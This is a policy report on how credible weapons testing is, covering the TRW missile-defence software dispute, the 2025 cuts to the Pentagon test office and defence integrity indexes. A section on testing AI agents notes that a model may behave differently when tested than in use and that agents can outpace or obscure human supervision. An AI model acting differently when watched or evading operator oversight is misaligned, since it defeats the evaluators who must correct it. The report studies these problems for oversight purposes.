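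Two groups checked the software while the Justice Department was deciding whether to join the lawsuit. One of them, Nichols Research, a contractor that helped the project office oversee the work, tested the software in 48 simulated attacks, and it met the requirement in 45. But the attacks were simple, and Nichols had given the software perfect knowledge of what the warhead and decoys would look like. Nichols also had the raw signals from the flight, and its engineers thought they could run the software on them within two weeks of receiving some missing information. They never did, citing limited resources.

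A Pentagon investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the programme office brought in the outside scientists. They wrote their own version of the software's main functions and got essentially the same result as TRW. But they relied on TRW's simulations and on the same third of the signals, after Boeing and TRW had processed them. One team member defended this by saying that Schwartz had not accused the companies of tampering with the raw data. GAO concluded that neither group had definitively proved or disproved TRW's claim.

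GAO did not settle the question either. It lacked the engineers and computers to repeat the analysis and wrote that it could not attest to the accuracy of TRW's claims. It mainly found that the companies had disclosed the key results and limitations in writing by April 1998, although undefined words such as "excellent" made misunderstanding more likely. Officials said they had heard about all the problems in August 1997, but nobody could produce a record of those conversations. In a companion report, GAO noted that project officials relied more on "insight" into the contractors' work than on oversight of it.

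TRW replied that GAO had found the company "acted properly" and did not withhold or manipulate key data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*. A TRW spokeswoman said three other government agencies had already dismissed the charges, according to Fox News' *GAO*, and the company said Schwartz had lacked the security clearance to see critical data. The Pentagon called the findings irrelevant because it had since chosen Raytheon's rival design. Both news outlets reported that the equipment could not tell the warhead from the decoys. GAO did not go that far, and in the results it examined, the software had ranked the mock warhead first.

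The dispute then spread to GAO itself. Its lead technical analyst on the inquiry, Subrata Ghoshroy, wrote to Howard Berman, one of the two members of Congress who had requested it. Ghoshroy (2005) said the team had found evidence that the contractors skewed the results, but that GAO had switched from asking whether anyone falsified data to asking whether the contractors disclosed the key results. GAO (2006) answered that it had changed the question to stay out of a pending lawsuit, that three internal reviews had not substantiated his charges, and that he had signed off on the report. GAO had not set out to decide whether there were any false claims, though it had found no concrete evidence of them.

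In March 1999, the Justice Department declined to join the suit, relying mainly on the two technical reviews. By February 2003 it had asked the court to dismiss the case to protect state secrets, according to the Office of Congressman Howard Berman's *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003). Berman's office later described the suit as "stifled".

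The public record does not prove that TRW falsified anything. Removing blurred signals is ordinary data cleaning, while removing signals because the software was starting to pick a decoy would be gaming the test, or falsification if the company hid the result. Either would leave the same shortened file. If the companies had written down before the flight which signals they would exclude, outsiders could have checked whether they followed their own rule.

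Officials later made the interception tests easier, for a defensible reason. An outside panel advised that hitting a warhead was difficult enough without decoys, so the programme manager cut the early tests to a single decoy, a large balloon. A hit under those conditions shows that the interceptor can steer into a target, but is little evidence that it can choose the right one among many.

### What 240 testing practices take for granted

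Even if a supplier reports every test run honestly, the buyer may not know how an AI agent will behave in use. Richard and colleagues examined this problem in their August 2026 review of testing for command and control, the work of directing forces and planning operations. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document explained what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen experts.

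The researchers identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, keeping only assumptions that a document stated or directly implied. They grouped the remaining eight assumptions into four clusters and argue that AI agents weaken all eight.

| Cluster | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can describe the system's behaviour, inputs and connections well enough in advance for a sample to represent the rest | The agent chooses its own sources and tools while it works |
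| Stability | Repeated trials are comparable, old evidence stays valid until somebody changes the system, and the goal stays the same | The agent's memory grows, small variations build up, and it reorders its priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Several agents each give a valid answer, but the answers conflict when combined |
| Supervisability | A human operator understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it | The agents act too fast or too obscurely for the operator to follow |

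In one of the review's examples, which concerns specifiability, an agent proposes to move two military units. One is a maintenance unit changing support areas. The other is protecting the main attack, and moving it would leave the attacking force exposed an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts the agent's actions by type would put both moves under "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one.

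Another example is an agent that maintains a picture of the ships in an area from one watch to the next. It stores both its own guesses and the sensor reports, and passes them to the next officer without distinguishing them. After a month its memory may have changed its behaviour, but the software version is the same, so nothing in current practice would prompt a retest. The original test data are still accurate, but they describe the agent as it was a month ago.

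The stability assumptions also affect the arithmetic of testing. The 3,000 faultless trials behind a claim of one error in 1,000 have to be independent. Suppose an agent makes those 3,000 decisions in 100 missions of 30 each, and that decisions within a mission have a correlation of 0.1, because each one builds on the last. A standard rough correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.9

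which leaves the equivalent of about 770 independent trials. These support a claim of only about one error in 250. Nobody has hidden a failure, but the tester who ignores the correlation overstates the evidence fourfold.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested than when it is in use, even if every person involved is honest.

Richard and colleagues think that if the methods mature, testers could still support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within set limits on a defined type of mission. Some of the evidence would have to come from monitoring the agent in service, so officials would need to keep reconsidering their decision to field it.

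The review's researchers saw only public documents, so they may have missed secret programmes that have already solved some of these problems. They found their interviewees through personal contacts. They inferred most of the weaknesses from the properties of agents and did no experiments. The review is therefore good evidence of what published testing methods assume, but weaker evidence of how often a real military agent would break those assumptions.

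### Why software could be easier to check

Software is also easier to retest, which would make cheating harder. Once testers have collected and labelled 3,000 pictures, they can run the recogniser on them again for little more than the cost of electricity. Assessing Bradken's steel, by contrast, cost the Navy millions of dollars. Nichols estimated that running TRW's software on the real flight signals would have taken two weeks.

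A tester can also keep an exact copy of the software, whereas no two steel castings or vests are identical. A computer can automatically record every picture, answer, setting and software version, so a false report has to match a detailed log instead of one handwritten figure. An evaluator with new pictures can find out in an afternoon whether a high score came from memorised pictures. If the recogniser gets 95 per cent on the supplier's pictures and 80 per cent on comparable new ones, the supplier needs to explain the gap.

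These advantages depend on who has access. A supplier that controls the log can delete the nine bad runs, and one that hosts the model on its own computers can change it after the test. The missile-defence programme took about four months to release key documents to GAO, which then lacked the people and machines to repeat the analysis. New test pictures also lose their value once the supplier can train on them. Collecting more still requires flying a drone over snow, which costs as much for AI as for any other weapon.

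An AI test is easier to falsify than a steel test if the supplier keeps the software, the data and the only log. It is probably harder to falsify if the buyer has its own copies, including sealed test data, can check which version of the software it has received, and has the staff to do this work.

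## How does a weapons evaluation office lose its independence?

A buyer needs its own experts to check a supplier's software. The Pentagon's test office was the American office best placed to employ them, but it lost most of its civilian posts in 2025. The defence secretary, who is one of the main readers of the office's reports, ordered the cuts. The office kept its legal powers, and nobody has shown that a contractor corrupted it.

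Evaluators can lose their independence to the people they evaluate or to the people they work for. If the official who judges the drone's recogniser hopes to work for its supplier one day, the report may be too favourable, which is capture by industry. If a minister instead halves the office's staff, nobody may have time to attend the winter trial, and the buyer gets a thin report or none. The supplier may gain in either case, so its gain doesn't reveal the cause. The remedies also differ. A ban on later jobs in industry addresses capture and a bigger budget addresses understaffing, but neither fixes the other problem.

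Both kinds of pressure work through the same channels: the appointment of the office's head, the office's budget, its staff's expertise and access to data, the choice of programmes it oversees, its freedom to publish, and its staff's later careers.

### Why Congress wanted a separate office

The Senate voted 91 to 5 in 1983 to create the test office. A letter to Hegseth released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) traces the vote to scandals over the Sergeant York gun and the M16, a rifle that malfunctioned when American troops used it in Vietnam. Lawmakers believed that neither they nor the Pentagon knew how well expensive weapons performed, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

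Congress therefore protected the director's appointment and access. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 10 Armed Forces*, the President must choose the director for fitness rather than politics, and the director may speak to the Secretary and deputy secretary without anyone's approval.

Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its staff check whether a service has designed a test correctly and carried it out as designed, and whether the data support the conclusions (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, 2025). William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, called the office "the hammer". By this account, the services test thoroughly because they know the office will otherwise tell Congress what they left out. That threat works only if the office's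 staff can spot an omission and have a way to make it known.

### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth signed a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). It limited the office to 15 military staff and 30 civilians, at most one of them a senior executive. All other civilian staff were to receive dismissal notices within seven days, and the existing senior executives went on leave immediately. Contracting officers also had seven days to end all contractor support. The office could request contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary.

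Hegseth also put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in temporary charge of the office without a Senate vote. Quade knew the work well, but he came from one of the services whose weapons the office evaluates, a kind of tie Congress had tried to avoid. There is no public evidence that he favoured the Navy.

The memorandum gives three reasons for the changes: an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, those functions slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and the changes would save more than $300 million a year. A Pentagon statement quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine added that the decision would return the office to the oversight role Congress intended and place "greater trust" in the services, which have their own test agencies.

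The estimated saving is hard to reconstruct. The office cost about $377 million a year, according to CBS News, so the cut would take roughly 80 per cent of its budget. Abolishing 96 civilian posts would save only $24 million a year, even at a generous $250,000 each. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the contract staff at between 100 and 200 people, and cutting 200 of them at $500,000 each would save another $100 million. The rest would have to come from other contracted work, or the estimate is too high. Members of Congress asked Hegseth in August 2026 who had calculated the saving and how.

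Some people who value the office also see a case for shrinking it. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and Pentagon acquisition chief, told the magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense". He called it useful but "burdensome". A programme manager loses weeks when a distant reviewer requires several revisions to a test plan, and the delay doesn't affect the reviewer.

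But work the law doesn't require can still be useful. Zacharias conceded that the office did many things the law doesn't mention, including outreach on new testing technologies, and said the services lacked the people to do it themselves. Methods for testing AI agents are immature, so this is a bad time to drop that work.

The services' loyalties are another problem for the argument that they can test their own weapons. Each service's test agency is separate from its programme offices, but both belong to a service that wants the weapon. LaPlante doubted that the Air Force's test centre would have the "clout" to get a fault corrected. The Marine Corps' long defence of the Osprey suggests how much resistance its testers could face from their own service.

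### How many people left

Published figures for the size of the office before the order range from 82 civilians to 126, mostly because they count different things.

- Defense News gives 126 authorised civilian posts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* adds that people filled only 106 of them. Both were reporting on GAO's June 2026 audit.
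- CBS News gives 118 civilian employees.
- Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a total staff of 94, including 82 civilians.
- A table in GAO's audit lists authorised civilian posts by area, and these add up to 89.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
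| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Both figures, 126 and 89, therefore come from the audit. The table has no row for the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which the reorganisation abolished. Its posts may account for some of the difference of 37. By January 2026 the office had lost about half its authorised civilian posts if it began with 89, and nearly two-thirds if it began with 126.

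Staffing had partly recovered by January, but unevenly. Cyber assessment had regained nearly all its posts, while land warfare had 5 of its 19 left. One of the depleted areas would presumably have to evaluate an Army drone that recognises targets, and the directorate with "emerging technologies" in its title no longer existed.

### Expertise, rank and data

The loss was greater than the staff numbers suggest, because the remaining staff had to cover subjects they didn't know. The office's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Defense News reported that electronic warfare was one of the gaps. An officer who knows ships can miss questions that a specialist would ask about a report on a radar jammer.

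The reorganisation also abolished the office's senior deputy director posts and gave their duties to action officers as a second job. The deputies had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service, which made them equal in rank to two-star generals when they argued with the services. A general's staff can more easily ignore an objection from someone several grades lower. The senior deputies had also kept the office running between directors and administrations. The current director told GAO that he was trying to turn the deputy roles into supervisory posts, though still a grade below the old ones.

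Contract analysts had supplied much of the technical knowledge. Many worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a government-funded non-profit research centre. According to CBS News, IDA's president, the retired general Norton Schwartz, told staff in June 2025 that the Pentagon was "terminating all IDA tasks" for the test office and that IDA could not keep its current workforce. IDA had an obvious financial interest in those contracts. LaPlante, who did not, said that people who know how to test complex weapons cannot be hired "off the street", and he expected AI to increase the need for them.

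The order's drafters may not have foreseen that ending the contract would also cut the office's staff off from the Pentagon's central store of raw test data, which IDA held. The staff lost access for about two months. Officers who had just taken over a departed colleague's weapons could not look up how those weapons had performed. A new evaluator of the recogniser would have had the summary that reported 95 vehicles out of 100, but not the log behind it. The staff also lost some of their secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee secret programmes.

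GAO asked whether the Pentagon should build its own data store. The old arrangement had protected the data from the suppliers but left the evaluators' access dependent on one contract.

### Fewer programmes to watch

The office can't object to a test it doesn't oversee. Its oversight list included between 237 and 266 programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, then shrank by 35 per cent in fiscal 2025, from 265 to 173.

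Other accounts of the list differ. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group, counted a fall from 251 programmes to 152, perhaps because it used lists with different dates. Breaking Defense wrote that the list had 173 programmes in May 2025 and that the office later removed 90, but GAO's table gives 173 as the number left after the removals.

Some of the removals were routine, because the office had finished testing the weapons or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged the programmes. In other cases the office decided that a programme no longer needed its oversight. A director with a third of the former staff might reasonably make that decision more often, even without pressure to spare a particular weapon. According to an earlier letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the evaluation office dropped the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, one of the service's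 highest priorities, which is meant to replace or supplement part of its Black Hawk helicopter fleet.

The shorter list of programmes did not make up for the lost staff. According to GAO's table, the office had about three programmes for each authorised civilian post before the order. With 173 programmes, it had nearly six per post at 30 posts and still almost four at 45. These ratios include administrative staff, so each action officer had a heavier load than the ratios indicate.

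Most weapons on the rapid acquisition pathway are not on the list. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of them, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110. Action officers told GAO they worried that the services could choose this pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. They were describing a possibility, not a known case, and a service may have an honest reason to want a weapon quickly. But an AI tool that reaches troops this way may never be evaluated by anyone outside its own service.

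### Reports that vanished from the website

On 30 July 2026 the test office removed the links to its annual reports, which went back 25 years. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. POGO found that the files were still on the website on 17 August for anyone who knew their addresses, and published copies.

Removing links to 25 years of reports on the faults of American weapons does very little for security if the files stay in place. A patient enemy could learn a good deal from the reports, but officials had already reviewed them for release, and foreign intelligence services have surely kept copies. The removal is most likely to keep the reports from voters, journalists and soldiers.

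Federal law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report, and a separate statute requires the Pentagon to publish reports mandated by Congress. POGO argues that the removal appears to violate these laws, but no court has ruled on this. Limits on what the reports disclose predate Hegseth. POGO objected to them in 2018 and 2022, under presidents of both parties.

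The test office depends on publication more than most government offices do, because it has few other means of influence. "DOT&E puts out that annual report, the press picks it up," LaPlante said, and Congress then pays attention. The report for 2024 ran to 498 pages. When the cuts came, Robert Behler, who directed the office in President Trump's first term, warned that 30 people could hardly produce the report, but they did produce one for fiscal 2025.

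### Later jobs in industry

The revolving door between the Pentagon and its suppliers is the channel most closely tied to capture by industry. The best figures on it cover the whole department rather than its testers specifically. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) counted 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials of the Pentagon working for 14 of the largest defence contractors in 2019. A 2008 GAO audit estimated that at least 422 such former officials could have been working on contracts overseen by their former office or command, and at least nine on contracts for which they had once been responsible.

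Most moves from testing offices to companies are legal, and many are useful. A company that employs a former tester may learn to design better trials. Counts of these moves do not show whether anyone softened a judgement in the hope of a job, as Darleen Druyun did over the price of tankers. That motive is discovered only if someone confesses or an investigator finds the messages.

A sudden purge can also push evaluators into jobs with weapons makers. Experienced evaluators who lose their posts need work, and weapons makers are among the few employers who want their skills. Those who remain can see that their own jobs are not secure. These incentives are only a reason to investigate, because no audit has traced where the test office's former staff went.

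### Was the motive corrupt?

No public evidence shows that anyone cut the test office in return for money or a favour, or to rescue a particular contractor's weapon. GAO's audit found reduced capacity and increased risk, but no misconduct. Defense News points out that the audit also did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught.

Zacharias and another former official suggested that the administration's motive was to field programmes such as Golden Dome, its planned missile-defence system, very quickly. "No testers, no failures," Zacharias said, and asked how a main contractor could lose then. This is an informed guess about who would benefit. In their August letter, members of Congress asked whether industry representatives helped choose the programmes that the office dropped, but their question isn't evidence either.

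The public record fits a simpler explanation, that officials put speed first and were shrinking the whole department. Hegseth has said repeatedly that speed matters more than avoiding mistakes in procurement, and in November 2025 he announced, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Quade acknowledged to Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) reports that the Pentagon lost more than 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, about 10 per cent, and did not consistently analyse the effects. The test office lost a far larger share, so officials did single it out, but the lack of consistent analysis was department-wide.

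The office's own verdicts are also evidence against capture by industry. Captured evaluators would be expected to pass more weapons, but the share that the office found effective fell in its first annual report after the cuts. The number of verdicts is more worrying, because the office judged the effectiveness of only 11 systems, down from an average of nearly 19 a year over the previous nine years. The drop may reflect which tests happened to finish, but fewer judgements, with no fall in their severity, would be expected if the office were being weakened from above.

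The oversight is still missing even if the motive was honest. If anything, an honest motive makes the problem harder to fix, because prosecutors have no crime to pursue and a later secretary can lawfully do the same.

### What Congress did about it

Members of both parties objected to the cuts. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said they "would amount to a reversal of congressional policy". In June 2025 the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee asked Hegseth to explain the cuts, given the "increasing need" for independent testing (Bertuca 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*).

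Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 then required the secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, and to provide resources for contracts with research centres such as IDA. These are the right things to protect, but the secretary who ordered the cuts still decides how much is enough. The members who wrote to Hegseth in August believe the audit shows he isn't meeting the requirement. GAO was more cautious, and asked whether the director has enough authority to set the office's staffing.

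Congress also ordered a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 spending law. By May 2026 the office had not delivered it.

The bill for fiscal 2027 could go further. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, with a section on the test office's deputy directors, whose posts had lost their rank. The House version would also allow the Pentagon to set up regional test hubs at sites that can simulate realistic threats. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) contains a section on an "alternative test and evaluation pathway" for selected programmes. Depending on the final wording, this pathway might speed up good testing or excuse programmes from it. A motion to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed, and by mid-September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a common text, according to POGO.

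### The Pentagon's AI office

The chief digital and AI office had less independence to lose than the test office because it never had the same legal protection. It did, however, have direct access to the Pentagon's leadership. Its predecessor, founded in 2018, answered to the Pentagon's chief information officer. In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, ordered a new office that would report directly to the deputy secretary, which was meant to give it more power.

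Steve Feinberg reversed this on 14 August 2025 by placing the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. In his memorandum, he promised closer links between research and use, clearer responsibility for AI platforms and faster delivery. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the office's predecessor, said the move signalled to the armed forces that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters replied that it would create a "powerful innovation engine" running from the laboratory to the battlefield.

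Both sides were arguing about how quickly the Pentagon would adopt AI, but the move matters for testing because it put the evaluators under an official whose job is to speed projects up. Officials said a similar position under the research chief had "impeded" the influence of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and Congress eventually ordered that unit's director to report directly to the secretary.

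The AI office also has very few people to do the checking. Its responsible-AI unit had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts in February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* from GAO's October audit. With 378 reported uses of AI, that was 126 per person. The services do most of the checking, so the unit doesn't have to examine every system, but three people would struggle even to read the services' assessments of themselves, let alone dispute them. The vacancies may be due to a hiring freeze, a shortage of candidates or a lack of interest from senior officials.

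### When the warning doesn't travel

Testers found the fault in Britain's Ajax armoured vehicle. The Ministry of Defence had ordered 589 of the vehicles from General Dynamics in a £5.5 billion programme. Soldiers who rode in them during trials complained of hearing problems and the effects of violent shaking.

In the *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), David King, the ministry's director of health and safety, traced what happened to the complaints. In a December 2018 safety notice, the Army restricted use of the vehicle because of vibration and said that it would need a design change, but nobody followed up on the design change. The trials continued to expose soldiers to harm despite warnings from government scientists and the Army's own trials unit.

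The barrister Clive Sheldon's *Ajax Lessons Learned Review* (2023) then examined why the people in charge had not reacted. It described strained relations between the organisations that ran the programme and a reluctance to pass bad news upwards. It found errors of judgement but no misconduct by any individual. The trials unit's findings were weakened before they reached the people who could have stopped the programme, even though nobody had bribed the unit or abolished it.

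The problem returned after the ministry thought it was solved. In early November 2025, the ministry declared the first Ajax vehicles ready for operations. Later that month, about 30 soldiers fell ill during an exercise with symptoms of noise and vibration exposure, and the Army stopped using the vehicle for training. In December, after another soldier reported symptoms, the ministry also paused trials of the vehicle. Luke Pollard, the minister responsible for procurement, told Parliament that before the November declaration, senior officials had assured him in writing that the vehicle was safe.

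## What do defence integrity indexes show about the credibility of testing?

Britain, whose minister received those written assurances about Ajax, does well in the main international comparison of corruption controls in defence. Transparency International UK (2021) reported that Britain scored 76 out of 100 in the 2020 Government Defence Integrity Index, while the G20 group of large economies averaged 49. The good score is consistent with the soldiers' sickness, because the index covers the rules and checks that make corruption harder, and the Ajax reviews blamed poor communication and errors of judgement, not corruption.

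### How assessors arrive at a score

Transparency International Defence & Security's *Government Defence Integrity Index Methods Paper* (2020) states that the index "is not a measurement of corruption". The index does not estimate stolen money or identify corrupt officials. It also differs from Transparency International's better-known *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025*, which ranks 182 countries by how corrupt their whole public sectors appear to be.

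The defence index has five risk areas:

- Political risk concerns defence policy and who scrutinises it.
- Financial risk includes secret budgets, audits and businesses that the armed forces own.
- Personnel risk includes pay, promotion, codes of conduct and the protection of whistleblowers.
- Operational risk concerns corruption while troops are deployed. It has nothing to do with operational testing, despite the similar name.
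- Procurement risk runs from the decision that a weapon is needed to its delivery.

The 77 questions across these areas are divided into 212 indicators. An expert on each country researches the answers, partly through confidential interviews, and normally needs at least two recent sources for each answer. The expert scores each indicator 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 by matching the evidence to written descriptions. Two outside reviewers check the work, and the government may comment. The process takes 12 to 14 months per country.

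Scores of 83 or more earn band A, which means very low corruption risk. Band B starts at 67, C at 50, D at 33 and E at 17, and scores below 17 fall in band F, which means critical risk. According to Transparency International Defence & Security's *Methodology*, a lack of transparency is as significant a risk as a lack of controls, so a ministry with good but secret checks can score badly.

Many index questions have one indicator for the law and another for what officials do. In *Resilience at Risk*, Ofori-Mensah, Brobbey and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between the two in 17 African states. On punishing corrupt suppliers, these states averaged 84 for the rules but 28 for enforcement. On access to defence information, they averaged 44 for the law and 7 for its effectiveness. Enforcement will matter more than the rules to a supplier weighing the gain from a false test result against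 the likely sanction.

The overall score is an unweighted average of five area scores, so it can hide large differences between them. In the 2025 edition, South Africa scored 48 overall, but its area scores were 79 for finance, 62 for political risk, 55 for personnel, 41 for procurement and 2 for operations.

Averaging also leaves very little room for any single control. Procurement has 18 scored questions, and the one on contract delivery has four indicators. If everything counts equally, a state that went from 0 to 100 on one of those indicators would raise its overall score by

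100 ÷ 4 ÷ 18 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.28 points

A government could therefore start checking every delivery properly, or stop doing so, and its overall score would barely move.

The British and Dutch foreign ministries sponsored the 2020 edition of the index, in which Britain scored well. There is no sign that the money affected any score, and the outside reviewers are a safeguard. Transparency International UK has since criticised the British government's anti-corruption strategy, saying that it recognises the risks in defence but makes few commitments to reduce them. Still, a government helping to pay for its own assessment raises the same kind of concern as a supplier paying for tests of its own weapons.

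### Old scores for most of the states that matter

The 2020 edition covered 86 countries, and Transparency International released the results in November 2021. Of these countries, 62 per cent scored 49 or lower, which put them at high to critical risk. New Zealand had the highest score, 85, and Sudan the lowest, 5. About half of the world's arms imports went to countries in the high-to-critical group. Over a third of the states assessed had little or no transparency about what they bought, according to Brobbey, Clamadieu and Guzman Orozco (2024), in *GDI 2025*.

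Transparency International Defence & Security planned the 2025 edition as about 60 country assessments, released region by region. The first 17, all in sub-Saharan Africa, came out in March 2026, and every state fell into band D, E or F. They averaged 24 for procurement and 12 for operations. Procurement scores ranged from 45 in Senegal to 4 in Niger, and 12 of the 17 states were in the two lowest bands.

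Eleven of the African states were also in the 2020 edition, which used a similar enough method to allow comparison. Their average procurement score fell from 21.4 to 20.4. South Africa's overall score fell from 57 to 48, and Niger, where the army seized power in 2023, dropped from 22 to 9.

The most recent release appears to be *High stakes and weak safeguards* (Clamadieu, Ofori-Mensah and colleagues, June 2026), which analyses the same 17 states. A lack of money may explain the wait for other regions. In April 2024, Brobbey and colleagues wrote that their organisation had enough funding for the African wave but was still seeking it for the other five.

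Until those waves appear, the newest scores for the United States, China, Britain and South Korea are from the 2020 edition. They predate both the cuts to the Pentagon test office and the creation of the board that can waive testing rules.

European states' 2020 bands also predate the continent's rearmament, so they don't reflect recent changes to procurement rules or recent corruption investigations. Francis Shin reports in *How to Address the Corruption Blind Spot in European Rearmament* (2026) that in October 2026 the Council of the EU raised the value above which European procurement rules apply to defence supply and service contracts from €432,000 to €2 million. National authorities have to check contracts below that value. Shin also reports that NATO's procurement agency suspended 15 contracts in 2025 during a bribery inquiry, and that Romanian police arrested a former senator accused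 of offering the defence minister €1 million over an arms deal.

### What the procurement questions ask

Transparency International's *2020 GDI Questionnaire* (2019), the scoring guide for the index, has 19 questions on procurement (57 to 75). The 2025 edition uses the same questions.

| Question | Subject | Bearing on weapons testing |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | Whether procurement law addresses corruption, and whether officials follow it | Indirect: skipping a test that the law requires would count as bypassing the law |
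| 58 | Whether each step of procurement is formal and public | Indirect: the steps include "sign-off" but not testing |
| 59 | Whether oversight bodies are independent, active and open | Close: a test office might count as one |
| 60 | Whether the government publishes planned purchases | Slight |
| 61 | Whether it publishes actual purchases | Slight: the details include price and delivery date, but not performance |
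| 62 | Whether suppliers need anti-corruption programmes | Slight |
| 63 | Whether purchases follow from a strategy and measurable requirements | Indirect: testers need a requirement to test against |
| 64 | How much buying is competitive | Indirect: a losing rival has a reason to challenge a doubtful result |
| 65 | Conflicts of interest, record-keeping and outside checks on tender specifications | Close: whoever writes the specification can set an easy pass mark |
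| 66 | Collusion in bidding | Slight |
| 67 | Whether suppliers deliver what they promised | Closest of all |
| 68 | Whether companies can complain safely | Indirect: a rival could complain of an unfair trial |
| 69 | Sanctions on corrupt suppliers | Indirect: it concerns bribery and corruption offences, which may not include a forged test report |
| 70 | Corruption checks on offsets, which are side deals requiring a foreign seller to invest in the buyer's country | None |
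| 71 | Monitoring of offsets | None |
| 72 | Competition for offsets | None |
| 73 | Control of agents and middlemen | None |
| 74 | Publication of financing terms | None |
| 75 | Political pressure on purchases (not scored) | Slight |

None of the 19 questions, and none of the other 58, covers whether a state has an independent test office or mentions AI. The methods paper also lists 12 kinds of institution that matter for defence integrity, including audit offices, military police and information commissioners, but not test offices. The index's designers set out to measure the risk of corruption, so these omissions are not really a fault. *From risk assessment to action* (Ofori-Mensah, Zhelyazkova and Gavin, 2024) describes the index's procurement area in terms of tenders, middlemen and offsets, which are common places for bribes.

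Question 67 comes nearest to testing. For full marks, officials must regularly report on whether a supplier has met its contract, someone must separately verify the appraisal of the supplier, and oversight agencies must receive information on the quality of the product. Yet South Korea's purchase of reinforced vests could have met much of this standard, because the vests passed a real firing test. Assessors using the questionnaire would have to find out where the extra layers were, which would require shooting at another vest.

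Question 65 includes outside verification that a tender's specifications are appropriate. Such verification could expose a specification written to suit one supplier, but it would not necessarily catch a requirement that officials relax after signing the contract, as happened with the V-22's permitted take-off distance.

In the top description under question 59, oversight bodies can summon witnesses and documents and cancel projects. Its examples of such bodies are parliamentary committees, national auditors and public procurement bureaus. The Pentagon test office has a right to records but cannot cancel a weapon, so it would not meet the top description by itself. An assessor might reasonably give the United States credit for Congress and GAO without looking at the test office.

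Some questions outside the procurement area are more relevant to false test results than most procurement questions. Question 36, in the personnel area, covers whistleblower protection, which is relevant because an employee found the altered cards at Bradken's foundry. Question 8 covers anti-corruption units inside defence ministries. One of its indicators is whether such a unit is outside the chain of command of the people it oversees, and whether they could shut down its work.

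That indicator would need only small changes to cover test offices, but it would be hard to score, as the Pentagon's case shows. The test office's director is outside the services' chain of command and reports directly to the secretary, which matches the description for the best score. The same secretary then removed most of the office's civilian posts, which comes close to the description for the worst. For the indicator to be useful, assessors would have to establish who can cut the office's staff and whether anyone can stop them.

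### Nine states compared

In the next table, a dash means that evidence is missing, not that the score is zero or the answer is "no". The first seven states make military AI or are trying to acquire it. The scores for South Africa and Nigeria are more recent. South Africa builds military drones and Nigeria flies armed drones bought abroad, but there is little public evidence of how much AI these drones use.

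| State | Latest edition | Overall score and band | Procurement score and band | Test office independent by law? | Endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2020 | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | 2020 | 76, B | – | – | Yes |
| France | 2020 | – | – | – | Yes |
| Germany | 2020 | – | – | – | Yes |
| South Korea | 2020 | – | – | – | Yes |
| Israel | 2020 | – | – | – | – |
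| China | 2020 | – | – | – | No |
| South Africa | 2025 | 48, D | 41, D | – | – |
| Nigeria | 2025 | 28, E | 23, E | – | – |

Transparency International scored all nine states, so the scores missing from the table exist, but they would be at least five years old. The gap in the column on test offices is more serious, because the index doesn't collect that information. To fill it, someone would have to read each country's defence laws and then check, as in the American case, whether the office still has enough people to do its work.

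The last column adds little about the quality of testing, since a state can endorse the declaration without having an independent test office.

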